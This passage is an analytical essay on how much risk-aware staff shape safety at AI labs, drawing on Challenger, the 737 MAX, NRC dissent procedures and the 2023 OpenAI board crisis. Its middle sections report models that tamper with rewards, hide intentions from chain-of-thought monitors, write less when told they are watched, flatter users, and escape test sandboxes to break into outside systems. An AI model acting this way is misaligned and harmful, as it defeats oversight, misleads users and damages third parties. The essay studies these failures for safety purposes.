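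Pierson's case is good evidence that a manager can agree with a warning and change little. He spoke early to someone with authority over the factory, with specific evidence and a specific demand, and Boeing still did not stop the line. The case is poor evidence that heeding him would have prevented the crashes, because stopping the line for a few weeks would have left MCAS in every aircraft. Pierson had no part in the aircraft's design and didn't know about the flaws in MCAS. He wonders whether the pace of assembly contributed to the crashes, but that remains only a possibility.

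Boeing's employees had failed, and the FAA's experts did not reliably do better. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), the committee found that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

### A formal right to disagree

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has procedures for staff who think it is making a mistake. Under an NRC (2015) directive, employees and contractors can file a "differing professional opinion" against an established staff view, an agency practice, a management decision or a policy. A separate "non-concurrence" process, described in an NRC poster, covers draft documents that staff are still reviewing.

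A panel of at least three people examines each differing opinion and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The person who filed the opinion can nominate one panel member. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, notes in *NRC's Decision Making* that the minimum of three keeps people sympathetic to the dissenter from forming a majority. The process still gives a dissenter more than Boisjoly had, because people outside the original argument must examine the objection and write down their conclusions.

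There is little evidence that the NRC's process for differing opinions changes decisions. In an early assessment of a revised version, the NRC counted nine differing opinions that it had accepted for review. Two of these had closed by the end of 2005, and both had led to improvements. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and an improvement may be much smaller than a reversed decision.

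The NRC (2014) reported on a survey of the 12 people who had filed differing opinions and still worked at the agency. All nine who replied said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. The survey left out anyone who had resigned, and a dissenter may think the process added value even if the decision went against her. In a 2000 audit, the NRC's inspector general found that the dissent processes were slow, that offices ran them inconsistently, and that they were not known for resolving disagreements effectively.

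Non-concurrences were still slow, historically taking 59 business days, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*. The agency now aims for 11 to 15 business days, after Congress told it to keep any delay from a dissent in proportion to the safety issue.

### What carries over to AI labs

Managers at frontier labs face pressures similar to those at Thiokol and Boeing. Thiokol had a major customer to please, Boeing had a rival aircraft to match, and the labs compete to release better models. In each case a delay does immediate, visible damage to the business, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain. An engineer who has to prove that a model will cause a disaster is in the same position as Boisjoly, so a lab's rule on who bears the burden of proof may matter more than how many worried people it employs.

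AI researchers are scarcer than most of the employees in these studies and cases, so they should fear dismissal less. But among the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed, fear of losing a job or promotion was one of the less common reasons for staying silent. A researcher whom every lab wants to hire can still fear being seen as a troublemaker by the team, or expect that speaking up will change nothing.

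An objector at an AI lab also has fewer agreed standards to cite. McDonald could argue that nobody had qualified the booster below 40°F, and NASA had written launch criteria, though Mulloy disagreed with him about what the temperature limit applied to. The nearest equivalents at AI labs are the companies' own safety frameworks. When people at a lab dispute whether a model is too dangerous to release, the chief executive may therefore have to settle what "too dangerous" means as well.

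AI labs also face weaker outside regulators. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, although it failed to use that power well. No American agency has to certify a frontier model before its release. A lab's engineers also have nothing like Hardy's promise to Thiokol that he would not go ahead against its advice.

A lab could copy the NRC's procedure without waiting for a regulator. Anthropic already accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its own policy, but a differing professional opinion can also challenge a decision that breaks no rule. A 12-week review would often finish after the model's release, but a two- or three-week review could fit into the release schedule. However, the NRC's managers, unlike a lab's, don't risk losing customers to a rival when they agree with a dissenter. A chief executive who set up such a panel would still be free to reject its advice, unless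 the board had agreed in advance to review any rejection.

Aerospace engineers can also learn from physical evidence. Boisjoly had photographs of soot from earlier flights but still lost the argument. AI staff had little comparable evidence of catastrophic risk until incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026. An incident like that gives a worried engineer something to show her managers. But if it does little lasting damage, the managers can cite it as evidence that the lab can cope, much as NASA did with each shuttle that came back with damaged seals.

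## Safety choices engineers make without asking executives

An engineer can often fix a grader without asking anyone, but has to persuade a manager to delay a launch, as Boisjoly tried to do. The table lists five kinds of everyday choice that affect safety. Its last column is partly guesswork because labs rarely publish who can overrule whom at this level.

| Choice | What a risk-aware engineer might do | Who could overrule her |
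|---|---|---|
| What training rewards | Remove tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and reward it for reporting that a task is broken | Whoever runs the training run and wants more tasks |
| Which data to leave out | Drop text about making weapons, or the outputs of an older model with a known fault | The head of pretraining or of later training |
| What to log and monitor | Run monitors on internal tests as well as on public products | Whoever controls the computing budget |
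| How to isolate a test | Check before every run that the sandbox has no route to the internet | A team lead with a deadline |
| Which failures block a launch | Report a fault as a reason to stop, instead of noting it for the next version | The executives who decide on release |

These choices can change how dangerous a model becomes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment with 80 of the company's own reinforcement learning environments (an environment is a task together with its grader and sandbox). Models had cheated in some of these during real training, and reviewers had found that the others allowed cheating. Anthropic trained a model on all 80. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model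 behaved much better in the cybersecurity simulations before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. A normal training run would dilute the bad environments with thousands of sound ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much one faulty grader matters. But an engineer who repairs faulty graders is probably making the model safer, whatever her job title.

Anthropic has also acted on smaller warning signs during training. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and it was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and changed the training environments. It does not say who noticed the notes or who approved the rollback.

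A precaution also has to be applied everywhere it is needed. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with filters that block help with biological weapons. But until April 2026, the filters did not run on about 133 million chats by its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Keeping graders from reading a model's reasoning

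One everyday precaution, which has a fairly full public history, is to hide a model's reasoning from the grader that scores its attempts during training. Frontier models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, typically another model, can read it for signs that the model plans to cheat or do harm. But if the grader can also read the reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that the grader scores highly. An engineer implements the precaution in the code that passes each attempt to the grader, so that the grader receives only the model's answers and actions.

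In March 2025, OpenAI researchers published evidence for the precaution of not penalising a model's thoughts during training. They used an older model to monitor a more capable one on programming tasks, and the more capable model sometimes wrote "Let's hack" before cheating. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating, as The Decoder reported in *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*.

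Four months later, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked the whole industry to protect this way of monitoring models. At the time, Tomek Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mikita Balesni worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Their co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

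The paper's main argument depends on how current models work. Nearly all of them use an architecture, the transformer, that can carry out only a limited number of reasoning steps in a row without writing something down. On a hard enough task, the model has to use its written reasoning as working memory. If the worst harms need long planning, some of that planning should therefore appear in the text. On easier tasks a model may still reason in writing out of habit, but it could stop. Korbak and colleagues listed several threats to monitoring:

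- Heavier reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from readable English.
- Grading the reasoning directly could teach models to disguise it.
- Grading only the answers could still change the reasoning, because the same parts of the network produce both.
- New architectures could let models reason in streams of numbers that nobody can read.

Korbak and colleagues thought grading the reasoning might sometimes improve a model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability, and they did not ask for a ban on it. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) then proposed two measures that are easy to run: legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning includes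 the steps needed to reach the answer).

The co-authors signed as individuals, so the paper committed no lab to anything, but OpenAI and Anthropic say they try to keep graders from seeing the reasoning. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the signatures show what some staff think but not what the labs' training code does. OpenAI has also partly met the request to publish measurements. In March 2026 it began reporting how well a model can alter its reasoning on instruction, as The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described.

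This is probably the best public example of staff changing a lab's culture. Researchers, many of them safety researchers, argued for the rule, and the engineers who build training environments now have to follow it. The example is weaker evidence about risk-aware capabilities staff, because none of these accounts shows whether the engineers' own views about catastrophe affected how carefully they followed the rule.

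### Where the precaution failed

Anthropic has broken the rule not to train against a model's chain of thought (CoT) at least three times. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists the cases. For Claude Opus 4, the company seems not to have decided whether to avoid the practice. For Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training samples. A separate error exposed it in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

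Redwood guessed that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It thought that someone who read exactly what the grader received in 100 random samples would probably have found the larger error. If 8% of samples contain an error, the chance that 100 random ones include none of them is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood estimated that noticing the larger error should have taken one person a few hours, and that a process to catch most such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It added that Anthropic's case that the models were safe relied little on reading their reasoning, so its staff may have taken more care elsewhere.

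OpenAI made the same kind of mistake. It built a system to detect graders that could see a model's reasoning, scanned its earlier training runs, and found several affected models. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* puts the share of affected attempts at 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models. He saw roughly a 3% chance that the training had taught them to stop mentioning worrying aims, such as seeking power.

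The rule is less effective with newer models, even when engineers follow it. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to change its reasoning in specified ways, and the model complied in 60.9% of cases. Two predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking, complied in 16.1% and 1.7% of cases, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. A model that can control its reasoning can also hide things from a monitor. When OpenAI told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. Astra's reasoning is therefore a less reliable guide to its behaviour, even though the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on several other safety tests, with about half as many serious warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

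An engineer who maintains graders can do little about this. She has even less say over whether the next model uses an architecture that reasons in numbers, because research leaders make that choice. Korbak and Balesni later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in autumn 2026. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes their parting letter, in which they urged the company to keep its models monitorable.

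### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testers can decide what to report but not whether to launch. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

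Before a launch, experienced model designers at OpenAI talk to the new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some reported that this model felt slightly off. They worried mainly about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. The automated tests looked good, but none that OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model liked it.

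OpenAI gave the results of automated tests and user trials more weight than its testers' impressions, and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule its testers because of those results.

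In the five-step chain, the testers noticed something, mentioned it, and got it considered in the launch decision, but did not change the decision. Their evidence was vague, and they had no rule to cite. OpenAI's tests for help to malicious users could block a launch, but it used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress. OpenAI has since promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. That should give testers more influence over later releases. However, OpenAI changed the rule after a public embarrassment, so the testers' original objection was only partly responsible for the change.

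These testers' work was closer to that of capabilities staff than safety staff, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were thinking about catastrophe. Their case shows how a lab treats expert unease when it decides whether to launch, whatever the experts believe about extinction.

### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Both companies employ many people who worry about catastrophic risk, and the mistakes behind both sets of incidents were mostly ordinary.

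OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, in sandboxes that should have had no internet access. The models got out, compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems, and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several causes:

- The tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts around its public products.
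- OpenAI monitored the written reasoning in many training runs, but it did not run those monitors on these tests.
- No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the models rarely gave up, so they tried increasingly risky methods.
- Earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for probing systems that they were supposed to leave alone.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

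Staff also saw warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, a team noticed models exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a security tool's alert to the models' messages but decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the models' activity caused an outage. The people leading the response did not know how significant the messages were. The tests resumed after repairs, and the break-in followed within a week.

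The May team learned of the danger in time, but its observation did not reach the people who needed it. The June decision is harder to reconcile with the claim that engineers make labs safer, because the on-call staff seem to have had the chance to stop the test and chose to continue. Engineers who don't have to ask executives can skip a precaution as easily as they can add one.

OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced, so a cautious engineer no longer has to persuade others that the danger is real to get a pause.

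Anthropic looked for similar incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, left the internet connection open, even though Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. Neither company noticed for about three months. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connection before each test, or watching the records in real time, could have revealed the problem sooner. The office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

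In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It also withdrew its earlier view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behaviour. It now thinks the models were reckless and read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on. When it tried new monitors on the records, those that read the models' reasoning after the fact missed the most worrying case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated, so even an undisturbed chain of thought can mislead whoever reads it.

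During the spring, Anthropic had overhauled its training environments and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But this work didn't cover evaluations, and Anthropic had mostly checked only a sample of their records afterwards. Conscientious staff can improve one part of a system while nobody is responsible for a closely related part.

These incidents cannot show whether labs with more worried staff have fewer accidents. Axios notes that Meta also admitted that its models had hacked real systems during testing, and nobody has published comparable accident rates. But the incidents are strong evidence against the idea that hiring people who care is enough to prevent accidents.

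### Budgets, deadlines and pace

An engineer can usually change a default if the change takes little work. An engineer would need no one's permission to spend a few hours reading grader inputs, and a team lead could probably approve a couple of weeks to build an automatic check. Executives still decide on precautions that require more time or resources.

Even safety work that engineers control can fail when development moves too fast. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that the system flagged, and reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms. Better reviewers would have helped, but they could not have slowed the arrival of new environments. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the process. During the freeze it flagged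 more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. A reviewer could have argued for the freeze but probably lacked the authority to order it.

Outsiders can see very little of this influence. Most of what they know comes from the labs' own accounts, which tend to appear after something has gone wrong. These accounts use "we" almost throughout, so readers can't tell a capabilities engineer's contribution from a safety researcher's or an executive's. Anthropic describes its approach as a blameless postmortem, a common engineering practice in which nobody is personally faulted, so that people will speak honestly. That is sensible inside a company, but it also hides who reported the problem.

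Even specialists have misjudged whether a lab was following its own rule. When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for exposing its models' reasoning to graders, it praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake and said it had heard that some people there were working hard to avoid it. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same mistake. Those people may still have limited the damage, and they may have built the system that detected the mistake, but there isn't enough public information to confirm either.

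Investigators with access to staff could learn more. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine its incidents for an initial eight weeks, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR. METR could ask who had doubts about the test set-up, whom they told, and what happened next.

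## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The clearest example of staff leverage at a frontier lab dates from November 2023. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, almost every employee, including capabilities and safety staff, signed a letter threatening to leave, and he had his job back within five days. The staff were objecting to a decision about who should run the company, not to a model or a training run.

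A nonprofit board then controlled all of OpenAI, including the commercial arm in which investors and employees held stakes. It could dismiss the chief executive without consulting either group. Its six members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer service Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

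### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. According to FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, they accused him of failing to be "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit the company that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Altman later testified that he had told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute it", Lopatto (2026) reported from court for The Verge.

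Over the weekend the directors looked for a way to run OpenAI without Altman. They discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Dario Amodei might have led both companies. Toner thought this was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Field and Lopatto (2026). Sutskever opposed it, and he recalled that the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission.

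On Sunday 19 November, Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. The directors refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest backer, also promised to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

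The staff letter appeared on Monday 20 November. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it in full. The signers wrote that the way the board dismissed Altman had undermined "our mission and company", and that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI. They said they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, and would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. The signers suggested Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, as the new directors.

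More than 500 employees had signed by late morning in New York. Silicon Republic later counted 599 names, and WIRED reported more than 730 in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. Sutskever also signed, although the letter demanded his own resignation. He had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, and he now said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

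The other three directors held out on Monday and were prepared to test whether staff would quit. By Wednesday 22 November, the two sides had agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Taylor became its chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. D'Angelo kept his seat, so the staff did not get everything they had asked for. In his first statement as chair, Taylor (2023) wrote that the board would focus on stabilising the company, recruiting more directors and improving its governance.

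### What the directors had against Altman

Most of what outsiders know about the board's reasons comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in California in spring 2026. Musk, a co-founder, accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission.

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had waited until most directors were no longer obviously friendly to Altman. At the board's request, he compiled evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His memo ran to 52 pages, and he sent it only to the three outside directors because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of the discussions.

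Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said that no single event had caused the dismissal. She had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman rejected these descriptions and told the court that he believed he was honest and trustworthy (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

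It is harder to say whether the dismissal was about safety. It was in the sense that a board can't check a chief executive's safety decisions if it can't believe what he tells it. At the time, Fortune (2023) relayed anonymous claims that Altman and Sutskever disagreed over how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit public harm. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting a colleague's opinion on whether the GPT-4 Turbo model had to go through OpenAI's internal safety review. But Sutskever got this from Murati, and under questioning he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

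The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It found that the directors had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. These findings call for some caution because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the two directors' independence.

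The directors' process was weak even if their suspicions were right. Toner acknowledged that they had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, looked at either man's personnel file, or consulted Microsoft or other investors. Sutskever did not speak to several of the witnesses his memo named. He later blamed haste, inexperience and "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

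The trial did not settle who was right about Altman. According to Dechert (2026), the law firm that represented Microsoft, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed all his claims.

### Why staff signed

Nobody surveyed the signers, so the evidence about their motives consists of the letter, a few public statements, later testimony and some anonymous interviews.

Loyalty is the simplest explanation for the signatures. Once the letter was public, many employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people". One researcher wrote that everyone was united and that this was "not a civil war", The Guardian reported. These posts are better evidence of attachment to colleagues and the company than of admiration for Altman. One employee anonymously told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter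 as a bargaining chip* (2023).

The directors' failure to explain themselves is the best-documented grievance. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* notes the letter's complaint that OpenAI's leaders had asked the board for specifics. Nadella, who had far better access than most employees, testified more than two years later that he "never got clarity" about the reasons. The board had a 52-page memo but did not share it. If the staff had seen the memo, some might have hesitated, though others would have objected that much of it was second-hand. The board's silence explains the staff's anger, but it doesn't fully explain why they demanded Altman's return when they could have demanded the reasons first.

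Employees had a financial motive to want Altman back quickly. They were selling some of their shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and the buyers had not yet paid. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, reported that investors had bought shares in April at a valuation of $29 billion. OpenAI's valuation had therefore almost tripled in seven months. The employee who doubted Altman's abilities also said that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake".

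The anonymous interviews are limited evidence, because DailyAI was summarising another outlet's report and a few employees can't speak for 747. But the financial incentive existed regardless of what anyone told a reporter, and it applied to most people with shares to sell, including those who worked on safety.

Some people also signed because they thought OpenAI would otherwise collapse. Sutskever's account is the most detailed from a named signer. He called his reversal a "Hail Mary" and testified, "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed", as Observer reported. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, which is a reason to doubt him, though he said in his deposition that he had not been worried about his equity that weekend. His earlier vote makes this somewhat more believable, since it put the company's future at great risk. But he may not have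 known how large the risk was, because he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

Fear of collapse is hard to separate from financial motives, because a collapse would have destroyed employees' shares as well as their work. An engineer who cared only about the mission had the same reason to sign as one who cared only about money.

Colleagues and executives also applied pressure. Staff pressed Sutskever throughout the weekend to change his position. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup". Her account is second-hand, and she is not a neutral witness. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that staff had heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's immediate return or the company's destruction, and that people were afraid to oppose him.

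The rising count probably added to the pressure on doubtful employees to sign. Once 730 people had signed, anyone who had not was one of about forty, and would have to keep working with those who had if Altman came back. Refusing would also have achieved almost nothing, because one fewer signature would not have changed the board's position.

Investors wanted the same outcome as the staff. Shontell, who edits Fortune, reported with the words "I understand" that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter, but she named neither the firm nor her source. Six hours later, Mathews described the investors' plans in the same magazine, including possible lawsuits against the board, but did not repeat the claim, which rests on Shontell's report alone and remains unconfirmed.

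The claim is plausible, since these firms stood to lose their investments and had few formal rights to protect them. If it is true, they helped threaten the outcome they most feared, the whole staff moving to Microsoft, so they must have expected the board to give in. But even if an investor wrote the whole letter, that would not explain why 747 people signed it. It would matter more for understanding the letter's demands, because an employee who wanted to ask the board only for an explanation had no such letter to sign.

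### Why the board gave in

The staff's threat was probably decisive. The directors had rejected Altman in person on Sunday and turned down the investors' appeals, but they gave in within two days of the letter. Hetzner (2023) concluded in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that the threat of losing the staff had ended the revolt against Altman.

The number of people who signed the letter mattered more than whether they meant it. If the directors had thought that each signer had only a 10% chance of leaving, they would still have expected to lose about 75 people, and more if team leads left first and their colleagues followed. A former employee told Business Insider that the letter was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Staff thought Microsoft slow and bureaucratic, and many were relieved not to have to go there. According to the same report, however, they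 were ready to leave OpenAI and would have looked for work at other AI start-ups. Rivals were already trying to recruit them, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, publicly offered to match any OpenAI researcher's pay.

Microsoft made the threat to resign much more credible. Staff who resign on principle usually risk their income, and at OpenAI they might also have risked equity under the company's exit contracts. Nadella's promise removed most of the risk to their income. He later acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement.

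Nadella was still closely involved in the result. He and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors for the board if Altman returned and vetoed at least two of them, though he described Microsoft's input as suggestions. According to The American Bazaar, he testified that he had been "very worried" that employees would leave en masse. Customers were also approaching Anthropic and other rivals in case OpenAI failed. A board facing these pressures might have compromised even if only half the staff had signed.

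Without the letter, the directors would have had a better chance of holding out. The investors had no control over the company, and their lawsuits would have taken months. Microsoft could have hired Altman and Brockman but would not have got the team that built the models. The staff's willingness to move, or to say that they would, made Microsoft's offer a threat the board could not ignore.

Because the staff's threat depended on Microsoft, the episode is limited evidence of what a threat to leave over safety would achieve. The staff were asking for something that the company's largest backer, its other investors and most of its executives also wanted. Engineers who threatened to resign unless OpenAI delayed a profitable model would face opposition from most of these people, and Microsoft would have no obvious reason to guarantee their jobs. To have the same leverage in a safety dispute,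 staff would need someone to support them and pay them if they left.

### Whether signing was compatible with caring about safety

The episode seems to count against the claim that staff check a lab's leaders. The board dismissed the chief executive, and the staff made it reverse the decision and forced out most of its members. Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI at the time, first in an applied role and later on preparing for artificial general intelligence. She testified that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

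An employee who feared an AI catastrophe could still have had good reasons to sign. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and had not mentioned a dangerous model. If the board had won, much of the staff might have moved to Microsoft and built the same systems there without a nonprofit board above them. Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band" that had created the technology, "one way or the other". Others might have gone to competing labs. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned that OpenAI's failure would scatter its teams and increase competition, which many people who worry about AI think would make the technology more dangerous. An employee who reasoned this way could have preferred a weakened board at OpenAI to one with hardly any staff left to oversee.

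This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the walkout happening. Each employee could say she had to sign because the others were going to leave, but her own signature made their threat more believable. If the risk-aware staff had jointly refused, the board might have had enough people to carry on. They had a weekend to find one another and agree to refuse, with almost no information from the board.

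The other defence is that staff would have acted differently if they had seen the directors' evidence. Sutskever and Murati had supplied most of that evidence, and both signed the letter. Sutskever also helped to lead the team working on how to control future models, so he can't have been indifferent to safety. Their signatures suggest that evidence of dishonesty would not have persuaded everyone to support the board. But by Monday both were also responding to a crisis caused by the dismissal. If the board had published its reasons on Friday, before anyone had threatened to leave, the staff might have split.

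The total is limited evidence of how many risk-aware staff signed. Only 23 employees did not sign, so if a fifth of the staff, or 154 people, were risk-aware, at least 131 of them (85%) signed. If only 30 were risk-aware, as few as 7 might have signed. Nobody has published a count of risk-aware staff at OpenAI in 2023, so both cases are only illustrations. A signature is also almost no evidence of what the signer believed about catastrophic risk, because nearly everyone signed.

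Signers who cared about oversight could instead have demanded that the board show its evidence to an independent investigator within two weeks, with Murati in charge until then. That would have protected the company without deciding in advance that the directors were wrong. An investigation did follow, but only after Altman had returned and three of the four directors who dismissed him had left the board. The letter may also have weakened the board's power over Altman well beyond that week, because future directors have to expect that staff could leave if they dismiss a popular chief executive.

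## Promises, reorganisations and policy changes after objections

OpenAI's staff won in November 2023 because almost all of them wanted the same thing at the same time. Safety objections usually come from a few people, so leaders can respond without giving in or dismissing them. They can promise to act, postpone the question, or move the objectors and their work to other teams. Sometimes leaders concede and change the decision.

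A leader can easily agree to a request without acting on it. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, suggested to Altman that the company "pivot to safety" by spending more on safeguards and pushing less hard to ship new models. Sherry reported in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that, by Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree but very little changed. Kokotajlo quit the following April. Only his side of the conversation is public. His request was also so broad that Altman may have believed the company was already doing it, whereas a promise with a number in it is easier to check.

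### The 20% compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means time on the specialised chips that train and run models. Sutskever and Jan Leike, another researcher, led the team, whose members were safety staff. The pledge gave the team a public commitment to cite whenever it asked for chips, though it may not have been a response to any particular objection.

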